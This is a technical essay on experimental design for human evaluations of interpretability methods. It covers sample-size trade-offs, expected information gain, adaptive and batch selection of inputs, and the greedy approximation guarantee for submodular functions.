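# Choosing what to show people in interpretability studies: Bayesian experimental design, batch active learning and submodular selection

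## What interpretability studies ask people, and what they cost

Interpretability research tries to make machine learning models understandable to people. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a price formula with two terms. Others write explanations of models that nobody can read directly, such as a phrase stating that one unit inside an image classifier responds to lizards. Researchers test whether people understand the result by showing them inputs (an apartment listing, a photograph, a passage of text) and recording their answers. One person's answer about one input is a *judgement*. The set of inputs the researcher chooses from is the *pool*, and it usually contains far more inputs than the budget covers.

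Several methods can help make that choice. Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics, ranks possible questions by how much their answers should reduce the researcher's uncertainty. Active learning, a closely related method from machine learning, uses an algorithm to pick the examples that people should label. Batch active learning picks several examples before seeing any of their labels. Submodular selection builds such a batch from items that do not repeat one another. How much these methods help depends on the task and the cost of each answer.

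### The tasks

In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and a model, or an explanation of the model, and predicts the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed people eight facts about New York apartments and asked what price a model would predict for each apartment. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds the results. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its weights or only a black box. After ten practice apartments, everyone judged the same twelve new ones. The first experiment recruited 1,250 people at $2.50 each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model predicted its output best.

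The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights were less likely to correct these mistakes, a result that ten ordinary apartments could not have produced.

The model's answer has to stay hidden during the test so that people can't copy it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study with a preregistered main measure, scored each participant on 20 such predictions. The paper treats the ability to predict a model as a minimal requirement, because someone who predicts a model well can still make poor decisions when working with it.

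Some studies use harder variants of simulation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) asked people to predict what the model would do with an edited input. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues asked the same people three kinds of question about rules for feeding or medicating imaginary aliens. Participants had to work out the system's recommendation (plain simulation), check a given recommendation against the rules, or say whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. The last kind took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than plain simulation, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong. So the form of the question alone can change both how long a judgement takes and how noisy it is.

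Asking people whether a concept is present in an input is much cheaper. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid raters $0.06 to mark which of 15 images showed a given concept, or $0.004 per judgement, and measured an error rate of about 13%. In the apartment experiment, the payment was about $0.21 per test apartment, although this also covered the practice round and further questions about each apartment.

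A third common task is to test explanations of the features in a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Researchers call each position in the list a feature, and the number there is the feature's activation. They hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, and they write a short explanation of what that thing is. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave annotators an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it, and asked which text the explanation fitted better. Guessing would score 25 out of 50 on average, and the average scores for the five explanation methods ran from 31.00 to 43.67.

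Payments per answer understate the cost, because researchers throw many answers away. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people and kept 367, excluding the others mostly because they failed the practice questions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a large crowdsourced study of single units in image models, reports 57,310 rejected responses, 10,570 of them rejected only because the worker had already taken part.

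### How small the human checks are

Recent work on sparse autoencoders involves very few people. In a study by He and colleagues, three annotators each evaluated 50 features, while the paper's autoencoders have between 16,384 and 131,072 features apiece. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) proposes a new way of training sparse autoencoders, and its three annotators worked through 30 features and made 450 activation predictions each. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the raters were two of the paper's authors, who scored explanations of 40 features on five-point scales without seeing the system's scores or each other's.

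In all three papers, language models do most of the scoring and people check it. This is reasonable when there are tens of thousands of features, but it means that a claim about human understanding can rest on about a hundred answers. The choice of inputs then matters more than it would in a study with thousands of answers.

### What the researcher wants to learn

A study's *estimand* is the quantity it sets out to estimate. This is often an average over the whole pool of inputs, such as how accurately people predict a model. The inputs shown must then represent the pool, or the researcher must know how they differ from it and correct for that. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the danger with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets and a pool of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If raters see only the three pictures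 that activate the neuron, "animal" fits all three and scores as well as the correct "pet". "Animal" is too broad, because the other three pictures also show animals but don't activate the neuron. Showing only the strongest activations, a common practice, therefore doesn't measure how well an explanation describes the neuron in general.

Finding the best of several models or explanation methods does not require a precise score for each. In the comparison by He and colleagues, explanations from Neuronpedia, a public platform for inspecting features, scored lowest at 31.00, while the top two methods scored 43.67 and 40.67. More judgements on the Neuronpedia explanations would make their score more precise but would hardly affect the choice of the best method. The useful inputs are those on which the top two methods' explanations lead people to different answers.

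A researcher may also want to learn what one person believes about the model. Suppose a participant in an apartment study believes either that the model uses only floor area or that it also uses the number of bathrooms. The participant's guess for a small apartment with three bathrooms would help show which, because the second belief leads to a higher guess, whereas both beliefs lead to a high guess for a large apartment with many bathrooms. But the small apartment may be untypical of the pool, so the guess may reveal little about average accuracy.

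Statisticians describe this kind of learning with a few terms. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the researcher gives to the possibilities before seeing an answer, say one half for each belief. The *posterior* is the same set after the answer. Getting from one to the other takes a *response model*, a statement of how likely each answer is under each possibility. If a person who counts bathrooms would guess high on the small apartment nine times in ten, and a person who ignores them one time in ten, then after a high guess the posterior probability of the bathroom belief is

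$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. For probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Here it falls from 1 bit to about 0.47.

### More inputs or more answers per input

For an average score the usual measure of uncertainty is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the average that a study finds and the true average over the pool. Suppose the researcher draws $n$ inputs and collects $m$ judgements on each. Some inputs are easier than others. Let $v_{\text{input}}$ be the variance, across the pool, of the average answer that each input would get from a very large crowd. Individual answers also scatter around their input's own average, because people differ and make slips;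 call the variance of that scatter $v_{\text{noise}}$. The variance of the study's average is then

$$\frac{v_{\text{input}}}{n} + \frac{v_{\text{noise}}}{nm},$$

and its square root is the standard error.

The formula holds only if the researcher draws the inputs independently and at random from a pool much larger than $n$. The errors in the judgements must also be independent, which in practice means that a different person makes each judgement and that these people don't confer.

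Suppose a study has a budget of 120 right-or-wrong judgements, with $v_{\text{input}} = 0.09$ and $v_{\text{noise}} = 0.16$. These values fit a task that people get right half the time overall, with success rates on individual inputs typically about 0.3 above or below that. One judgement on each of 120 inputs gives a variance of $0.09/120 + 0.16/120 \approx 0.0021$ and a standard error of about 0.046. Three judgements on each of 40 inputs give a variance of $0.09/40 + 0.16/120 \approx 0.0036$ and a standard error of about 0.060. With three judgements per input, the researcher would need 69 inputs, or 207 judgements, to reduce the standard error to 0.046.

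In general, when the total number of judgements $nm$ is fixed, the noise term stays constant and the input term shrinks as $n$ grows. If all judgements cost the same, one per input is therefore best for estimating a plain average. However, the researcher needs repeated judgements of the same input to tell noise from real differences between inputs. Repeats also save money when preparing an input costs more than getting a judgement about it.

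Adding participants cannot make up for having too few inputs. With twelve inputs and the same $v_{\text{input}}$, the standard error stays above 0.087 however many people answer. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 998 people predicted the model's price for the same twelve apartments. This suited their purpose of comparing ways to present the model, because an apartment's difficulty cancels out of the comparison if it is the same under every presentation. But twelve apartments would be a weak basis for estimating how well people predict the model over all apartments in the neighbourhood.

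When the same few people answer everything, their errors are no longer independent, because one person may be stricter or more skilled than another across all their answers. The variance gains a term $v_{\text{person}}/k$, where $k$ is the number of people and $v_{\text{person}}$ is the variance of their personal averages. Suppose 0.01 of the 0.16 above comes from such differences, which means that people's success rates typically differ from the average by 0.1. If three people split the 120 inputs between them, the standard error is about 0.073 instead of 0.046. If all three answer the same 40 inputs, it is about 0.083. In either case, getting it below 0.058 requires more people, not just more inputs. These figures leave out learning and fatigue, which also make a person's answers correlated.

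The three-annotator checks therefore look fragile. In He and colleagues' study, the best method scored 131 right answers out of 150 and the runner-up 122, a gap of 6 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 4 points, so the data do not firmly establish which method is better. The true standard error could be smaller because the same people judged both methods, or larger because all three people saw the same 50 features. In Liu and colleagues' study, two raters made the same pass-or-fail decision about an explanation's plausibility for 37 of 40 features. That is good agreement, but the raters were researchers from one team and may share a bias that their agreement would not reveal.

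### Random selection as the baseline

Plain random selection gives every input in the pool the same chance of appearing. The average of the answers is then an unbiased estimate of how similar participants would score over the whole pool, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws. This holds whatever makes an input hard, so the researcher needs no response model or guess about which inputs matter. If each input is judged once, by a different person, the researcher can also calculate the standard error directly from the spread of the answers.

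Every method more sophisticated than random selection relies on a response model, a machine's prediction of the answers, or earlier judgements that had to be paid for. If these are misleading, the method can do worse than random selection, so it has to be shown to produce a smaller error for the same spending. Other goals need the same comparison with a different baseline. When the aim is to find the best explanation method, the baseline is to split the judgements evenly among the candidates. When the aim is to learn how a person thinks the model works, the baseline is to ask about inputs drawn at random.

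Random selection, as the baseline, should spread its judgements over as many inputs as the new method does. If the new method collects one judgement on each of 120 inputs and random selection collects three on each of 40, the wider spread alone can reduce the error from 0.060 to 0.046, even if the new method chooses inputs no better than random selection does. When both are spread equally, a useful measure is the number of random judgements needed to reach the new method's error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so random selection would need four times as many judgements to match a method that halves the error.

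## How much one more judgement is expected to tell us

A high guess for the small apartment with three bathrooms cuts the researcher's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the *information gain* from that answer. But the researcher has to pick the apartment before hearing the answer, so they use the average gain over the person's possible answers, weighting each by its probability. This average is the *expected information gain*.

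Lindley introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He derived it from Claude Shannon's work on entropy and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. A study of what a participant believes about a model is one such experiment. For decisions, such as picking the best of several explanation methods, researchers often prefer other scores, such as those used in Bayesian optimisation.

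### From the definition to a usable score

Write $\theta$ for the unknown, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the answer. The researcher needs a prior $p(\theta)$ and a response model $p(y \mid \theta, x)$. Together they give the overall probability of each answer, $p(y \mid x) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, x)$. With $H$ for entropy, the expected information gain is

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, H(\theta \mid y, x).$$

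Suppose the researcher asks whether the model will price a large apartment with one bathroom above a million dollars. The two possible beliefs, that only floor area counts or that bathrooms count too, again have probability one half each. Someone who thinks only floor area counts says "yes" with probability 0.9, and someone who also counts bathrooms says "yes" with probability 0.6. The overall probability of "yes" is therefore 0.75. After a "yes", the bathroom belief has probability 0.4 and the entropy is 0.971 bits, a gain of 0.029. After a "no", the bathroom belief has probability 0.8 and the entropy is 0.722 bits, a gain of 0.278. The expected gain is $0.75 \times 0.029 + 0.25 \times 0.278 \approx 0.091$ bits.

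Calculated this way, the score requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every input in the pool. A short rearrangement avoids that. The definition is the same as

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \sum_{\theta, y} p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, x) \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid y, x)}{p(\theta)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals $p(y \mid \theta, x) / p(y \mid x)$. Putting that in and splitting the logarithm gives

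$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\, H(y \mid \theta, x).$$

The score is now the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the researcher already knew $\theta$. This is the *mutual information* between $\theta$ and the answer. On average, learning the answer reduces uncertainty about $\theta$ by as much as learning $\theta$ would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the rearranged form to choose training examples and named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement. An input scores highly when each possible value of $\theta$ leads to a confident prediction and the predictions differ.

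### Uncertain answers and informative answers

A simpler rule is to ask about the input whose answer is hardest to predict. The table compares this rule with expected gain for three apartments.

| Apartment | "Yes" if only area counts | "Yes" if bathrooms count too | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the belief is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, three bathrooms | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
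| Medium, close to a million dollars | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large, one bathroom | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.811 | 0.720 | 0.091 |

The answers for the small and medium apartments are equally uncertain, so the simpler rule ranks them equally. It ranks the medium apartment above the large one, although a judgement on the medium apartment gives no information about the belief, because people are unsure about that apartment whatever they believe. Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of the same failure, in which selection by uncertainty repeatedly picked inputs near the boundary between two classes or in regions where the answers were very noisy. The rule works when the noise is the same for every input, because the subtracted term is then a constant. But in a study of neuron explanations, it would use up judgements on blurred or ambiguous pictures.

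The table also shows when choosing an apartment is better than picking one at random. If the pool holds equal numbers of the three kinds, a random pick gives 0.207 bits on average and the best pick gives 0.531. If one apartment in a hundred is small and the rest are medium, a random pick gives about 0.005 bits on average, so choosing gives about a hundred times as much. If all the apartments are small, choosing has no advantage over a random pick.

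A list of two beliefs is too short for most studies. Houlsby and colleagues worked with a *Gaussian process*, a response model that gives every input a hidden score and assumes that similar inputs have similar scores. A judgement on one input then carries information about its neighbours. The probability of a "yes" is $\Phi(f)$, where $f$ is the hidden score and $\Phi$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from very negative to very positive. If the researcher's current knowledge of an input's score is roughly a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected gain in bits is approximately

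$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}},$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability $p$. When $\mu = 0$, the predicted answer is an even bet whatever the variance. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ the gain is only about 0.04 bits, because the researcher already knows that people split evenly on this input. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ it is about 0.54 bits, because people might nearly all say "yes" or nearly all say "no".

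### Choosing one question after another

The score is most useful when the researcher can see each answer before choosing the next input. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop. The researcher writes down a response model and a prior, calculates the expected gain for every input in the pool, shows the one with the highest expected gain, and updates the prior with the answer. The posterior becomes the prior for the next round.

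In the apartment example, the researcher first asks about a small apartment with three bathrooms, and a "yes" raises the probability of the bathroom belief to 0.9. The expected gain from another apartment of the same kind is now 0.211 bits instead of 0.531, and from the large apartment 0.030 instead of 0.091, so the researcher asks about the small kind again. It should be a different apartment, since a person who sees the same one twice may simply repeat the first answer. A second "yes" raises the probability to 0.988, after which a third question of this kind would have an expected gain of only 0.030 bits. A "no" to the second question would instead return the probability to 0.5 and the uncertainty to a full bit, so a single answer can increase uncertainty. The expected gain is still never negative, because it weights each answer by its probability.

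The researcher can use the falling gains to decide when to stop, by setting a minimum gain that justifies another judgement and ending the session when no input reaches it. With a minimum of 0.05 bits, the session here would end after two matching answers.

The loop is *greedy*: it picks the best next question without considering the questions after it. Houlsby and colleagues note that finding the best whole set of questions is computationally intractable in general, and they cite results showing that greedy selection can do nearly as well. Rainforth and colleagues are more critical of greedy selection because it ignores how one question can change what the researcher learns from later ones. They still expect the loop to do better than a set of inputs fixed in advance, since it uses the answers as they arrive. When a researcher must choose several inputs before seeing any answers, two inputs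 with high scores may also provide the same information.

### Computing the gain

With two beliefs and two answers, a researcher can calculate the gain by hand in a minute. In a more realistic study, the unknown might be the weight that a participant thinks the model gives to each of eight facts about an apartment. There are infinitely many combinations of weights, so the researcher has to average over a random sample of them.

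The gain is still easy to estimate for yes/no judgements. The researcher draws perhaps a thousand combinations from the current posterior and works out the probability of a "yes" under each. The gain is approximately the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the entropies. For a pool of 1,000 inputs with two possible answers each, the original definition requires 2,000 posterior updates before every question, whereas this rearranged form needs only the posterior the researcher already has. Many interpretability tasks are this easy, including yes/no ratings of a concept and choices between two texts.

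The expected gain is harder to compute for free numerical answers, such as a guess at a price, because the researcher cannot list them all. Instead, the researcher can repeatedly draw a value of $\theta$, simulate an answer $y$ from the response model, and record $\log p(y \mid \theta, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$. The average of the recorded differences estimates the expected gain. But $p(y \mid x)$ is itself an average over all values of $\theta$, so each simulated answer requires another round of sampling. This method is called *nested Monte Carlo*. With $N$ simulated answers and $M$ inner samples for each, the number of evaluations of the response model grows with $N \times M$. With 10,000 answers and 100 inner samples, scoring one input takes a million evaluations and scoring a pool of 1,000 inputs takes a billion, and the participant has to wait for them before seeing the next question.

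The estimate is also biased, because the logarithm of a noisy average differs systematically from the logarithm of the true average. Rainforth and colleagues give the mean squared error as roughly $a/N + b/M^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the problem. It is most efficient to make $M$ proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. Halving the typical error then takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for ordinary Monte Carlo.

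*Variational* methods replace the inner sampling with an approximation that the researcher fits once. One version fits a simple distribution $q(y \mid x)$ to simulated answers and uses it in place of $p(y \mid x)$. The cost of fitting is then added to the cost of averaging instead of multiplying it. The result, apart from sampling error, can never be lower than the true gain:

$$\text{EIG}(x) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid \theta, x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right].$$

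Another version fits an approximate posterior $q(\theta \mid y, x)$, a rule for guessing the unknown from the answer, and gives a lower bound:

$$\text{EIG}(x) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\theta \mid y, x) - \log p(\theta)\right].$$

This estimate is a lower bound because an imperfect rule for guessing cannot extract more information than the answer contains. Both bounds are exact when the approximation is perfect. The researcher can use them together to see how large the error in the estimated gain could be.

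A third approach does nearly all the computing before the experiment. The researcher simulates many complete experiments and trains a neural network, called a *design policy*, to choose the next input from the questions and answers so far. During the real experiment the network chooses each input almost instantly, and the same network works for every participant. Because training rewards the information gained over the whole session, the policy can also learn to plan ahead. Rainforth and colleagues report that such policies have gathered more information than greedy selection, partly because they avoid the errors from approximating the posterior at every step.

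Later evidence is less favourable to adaptive policies. *TESTBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing methods on eight simulated tasks, training each for 12 hours on the same hardware. No method was best on every task, and on several tasks a set of inputs optimised once and then held fixed did about as well as the adaptive policies. Small details of the network also had large effects. In a task of locating hidden sources, giving the policy the round number raised the information gained from about 5.7 to 14.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Ranking the methods by information gained sometimes gave a different order from ranking them by error in the final estimate. Before building an adaptive system, a researcher should therefore compare the adaptive approach with a well-chosen fixed set. A fixed set needs no computing between answers, and participants are easier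 to compare because they all see the same inputs.

Most design policies also cannot use knowledge that arrives after training, such as the results of a pilot. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, trained a policy that accepts a stated prior or earlier participants' answers at the start of a session. A filter discards this material if it conflicts with the current participant's answers. On four benchmarks, the policy learned faster in the early rounds when the knowledge was reliable, and did about as well as a policy given no such knowledge when it was misleading. This would suit a study in which participants arrive one after another, but the benchmarks were all simulated.

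### Information about the quantity that matters

A response model usually contains more unknowns than the researcher cares about. Suppose the researcher also doesn't know whether the participant reads the listings carefully, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. Careless participants answer at random. Careful participants have a 0.95 probability of saying "yes" to a very large apartment with four bathrooms, whichever belief they hold. For a smallish apartment with an extra bathroom, that probability is 0.8 if they count bathrooms and 0.2 if they don't.

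A judgement on the very large apartment is expected to give 0.205 bits of information, all about carefulness. A judgement on the smallish apartment is expected to give 0.139 bits, of which 0.066 are about the belief. A researcher who chose by total information about the belief and carefulness would therefore pick the very large apartment and learn nothing about the belief.

The remedy is to calculate the gain for the quantity of interest alone. Houlsby and colleagues divide the unknowns into those of interest, $\theta^+$, and the rest, $\theta^-$, which statisticians call *nuisance parameters*. The score becomes

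$$H(y \mid x) - \sum_{\theta^+} p(\theta^+)\, H(y \mid \theta^+, x),$$

where the researcher averages the answer probabilities over the nuisance parameters before taking the entropy in the second term. For the very large apartment this score is zero. It costs more to compute, because each value of $\theta^+$ needs its own average over $\theta^-$.

Even when a researcher ignores the nuisance parameters in choosing a question, Rainforth and colleagues advise updating the beliefs about every unknown after each answer, since otherwise later choices waste information already collected. Knowing that a participant is careful makes that person's next answer more informative. In the example, though, the more direct approach of asking two questions about smallish apartments with an extra bathroom works better. It brings 0.115 bits about the belief, compared with a total of 0.084 bits from one question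 about each apartment.

The quantity of interest can be a future observation instead of a model parameter. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) distinguishes the information that data carry about a parameter from the information they carry about future observations. In an interpretability study, those observations could be the participant's answers on the rest of the pool. Rainforth and colleagues report an argument that active learning should usually target such predictions, because the user of a trained model cares about its predictions, not its parameters.

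Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, used such a score to choose which questions to ask an expert about the features in a linear regression with very little training data, for example whether a feature was relevant. Their method asked about the feature for which an answer would, on average, most change the model's predictions across the training inputs. In one set of simulations, the regression had 10 training examples and up to 200 features, only 10 of which mattered. With 200 features, predictions were still poor after 50 questions about randomly chosen features, whereas questions chosen by the method led to good predictions. The simulated expert's yes/no answers about relevance were right 95% of the time, and the response model assumed exactly that accuracy. Predictions also improved in a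 proof-of-concept experiment with real users.

### An adaptive experiment with 200 people

*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) tested the adaptive loop with 200 people recruited online, who all took part in two experiments built from trivia questions.

The first experiment measured how much each person knew about a topic, with as few questions as possible from a set of 15. The response model gives person $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and question $d$ a difficulty $\delta_d$, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

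$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_d)}}.$$

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Very easy and very hard questions reveal little about most people, because the result is nearly certain beforehand. The program started without the difficulties and estimated them from the participants' answers. It used a variational estimate of the expected information gain and stopped when no remaining question had an expected gain of at least 0.04 nats, or about 0.058 bits.

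Participants answered 9.9 questions on average, about a third fewer than the full 15. Early participants answered nearly all 15, and the number fell as the program learned which questions were hard. Gautheron and colleagues point out that the test is unequal because later participants are likely to get more accurate scores than earlier ones. That would matter in an interpretability study that compared people who took part at different times.

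The live experiment could not show how much accuracy was lost by skipping questions, because nobody answered the skipped ones. Gautheron and colleagues therefore replayed the method on an older dataset in which people had answered all 15 questions, choosing questions as before and looking up each person's recorded answer. The method used 9.6 questions on average, and its ability estimates closely matched those from all 15 ($R^2 = 0.96$). Some of that agreement is automatic, since the 9.6 answers were also among the 15. A fairer test compares the method with the same number of randomly chosen questions. The adaptively chosen questions provided 0.76 of the 0.79 nats of information about each person's ability available from all 15, and the random ones provided less. The paper's headline figure of 30 to 40% fewer questions therefore comes from the live experiment, while the evidence that the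 shorter test remains accurate comes from the replay.

In the second experiment, the program looked for the trivia question that best separates people with a college education from people without one. Each participant answered 5 of 15 questions about American history. The score added a bonus for questions that already seemed to separate the groups well, so that the program would collect more judgements on them. A replay again followed the live run with the 200 participants, this time on complete answers from another 200 people, with 300 simulated runs per strategy. The adaptive method picked the question that was best in the complete data up to about three times as often as an even split of the judgements did.

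This is weaker evidence for expected information gain than it looks. The method's success depended on the size of the bonus. Adaptive methods with no information term, such as Thompson sampling, also beat the even split and sometimes matched the new method. The comparison covers only one set of real questions, and Gautheron and colleagues warn against generalising from it, although they found similar patterns in wider simulations.

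Trivia questions resemble forward simulation in that both have right answers, vary in difficulty and differ in how well they separate people. A researcher could treat understanding of a model as the ability and the pool of inputs as the questions. But Gautheron and colleagues did not study explanations or models, and neither did Daee and colleagues, whose experts supplied knowledge to a regression instead of showing that they understood it. Their results make the method plausible for interpretability studies but do not test it there. A single number for ability may also fit less well, since a participant can understand how a model uses floor area and misunderstand how it uses bathrooms.

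### Questions that allow more than two answers

A yes/no answer gives at most 1 bit of information, however well the researcher chooses the input. A question with more possible answers can give more. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, studied two such questions for sorting words into positive and negative. An exemplar question shows several words and asks the person to pick the most positive or most negative one and label it. A ranking question asks the person to put all the words in order and mark the last positive one.

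The response model gives each word a score and assumes that people choose words with higher scores more often. For a choice of the most positive word from a set, the probability of picking word $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_i$ is the word's score after scaling for noise. The model treats a ranking as a series of such choices, each from the words that remain. The researcher can then calculate the expected gain as before, with whole sets of words as the candidates.

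The table shows the effect of using four words per question. The response times come from models fitted to real people's answers, while the numbers of questions come from annotators whom Martín-Urcelay and colleagues simulated from human ratings. The last column is the response time multiplied by the number of questions.

| Question | Most information possible | Time per question | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
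|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
| Rank four and mark the last positive | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

(For ranking, the paper prints about 4.3 bits, but there are 120 possible answers, and the logarithm of 120 is 6.9.)

Ranking cuts the number of questions by 85%, but each one takes four times as long, so picking one word of four is slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each question's expected gain by its expected cost and asking the one with the most bits per second. In the word task this cut the total time by more than 57% compared with active learning from labels alone. The same division works when the cost is money, or when inputs differ in length. A long passage with twice the expected gain of a short one is a worse choice if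 it takes three times as long to read.

Interpretability researchers could show people four texts and ask which one fits an explanation best, much as He and colleagues did with two. If people also ranked the texts and marked the last one that fits, their answers would give a yes/no rating for each text. These ratings might not be able to replace ratings of texts shown one at a time, because people may accept a weak match beside three worse ones when they would have rejected it alone. A researcher who wants to estimate how people judge single texts would have to compare the two kinds of rating on a sample before relying on the cheaper ranking.

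## Choosing several inputs at once

In many studies, researchers can't wait for each answer before choosing the next input. On a crowdsourcing site, hundreds of people may answer within the same hour, so the program has to choose inputs for most of them before it has the others' answers. Other researchers fix the questionnaire in advance because they have preregistered it or want every participant to see the same inputs, as in the apartment experiments. Either way, the researcher needs a *batch*, a set of inputs chosen together before any answer to them arrives.

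Choosing the inputs with the highest individual expected information gain can produce a very poor batch, because high-scoring inputs often provide information about the same thing.

### The value of asking twice

Suppose a batch contains two small apartments with three bathrooms. As before, the two beliefs about bathrooms are equally likely, and the probability of a "yes" is 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Suppose also that the answers are independent given the belief, meaning that if the researcher already knew the belief, hearing one answer would not help predict the other.

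Two "yes" answers then have probability $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$, and so do two "no" answers. Each of the two mixed patterns has probability 0.09. The entropy of the pair of answers is 1.680 bits. Knowing the belief would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty in each answer, or 0.938 in both, so the pair is expected to give

$$1.680 - 0.938 = 0.742 \text{ bits.}$$

Each apartment alone gives 0.531 bits. Adding the two scores gives 1.062 bits, which is more than the single bit there is to learn. Once the first apartment has been shown, the second adds only 0.211 bits.

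Repeating a question can still be worthwhile if nothing else in the pool is more useful. But suppose the researcher also wants to know whether the participant thinks the model uses the distance to the subway, a belief independent of the one about bathrooms. A question about another apartment tests the subway belief less sharply, with "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and gives 0.278 bits. Ranking questions by their individual scores selects the two bathroom questions, which together give 0.742 bits, while one question of each kind gives $0.531 + 0.278 = 0.809$ bits. If the pool holds twenty bathroom apartments, the twenty highest-scoring questions include none about the subway.

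### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

Write $f(A)$ for the value of a batch $A$. The function $f$ is *submodular* if, whenever $A$ is contained in $B$ and $x$ lies outside $B$,

$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B).$$

An item never adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one. The function is *monotone* if adding an item never lowers its value.

A simple case is a study in which people apply six written rules, and the value of a batch is the number of rules that at least one of its inputs tests. An input adds less to a batch that already tests some of the same rules, so this function is submodular. It is also monotone.

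The *greedy algorithm* starts with an empty batch and repeatedly adds the item that raises $f$ the most, until the batch has $k$ items. It can miss the best batch. Suppose input P tests rules 1 to 3, input Q tests rules 4 to 6, and input R tests rules 2 to 5. For a batch of two, the algorithm picks R first, and either remaining input then adds only one rule, for a total of five, whereas P and Q together test all six. But checking every batch is infeasible for a pool of realistic size, because 1,000 inputs allow about $3.4 \times 10^{41}$ different batches of 20.

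Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if $f$ is monotone and submodular and an empty batch is worth zero, the greedy algorithm's batch is worth at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as much as the best batch of the same size. Let $A^*$ be the best batch of $k$ items and $A_i$ the greedy batch after $i$ picks. The proof takes five steps.

1. Adding the greedy items to the best batch can't lower its value, so $f(A^*) \le f(A_i \cup A^*)$.

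2. Now start from $A_i$ and add the items of $A^*$ one at a time. By submodularity, each adds at most what it would add to $A_i$ alone. Therefore
$$f(A^*) \le f(A_i) + \sum_{x \in A^*} \big[f(A_i \cup \{x\}) - f(A_i)\big].$$

3. The greedy algorithm picks the item with the largest gain, so none of the $k$ terms in the sum exceeds the gain from its next pick. This gives
$$f(A^*) - f(A_i) \le k\,\big[f(A_{i+1}) - f(A_i)\big].$$

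4. The left side is the gap between the greedy batch and the best one. Each pick therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the gap that remains, and leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of it.

5. The gap is $f(A^*)$ at the start. After $k$ picks it is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k f(A^*)$, which is at most $f(A^*)/e$ because $1 - u \le e^{-u}$ for every $u$.

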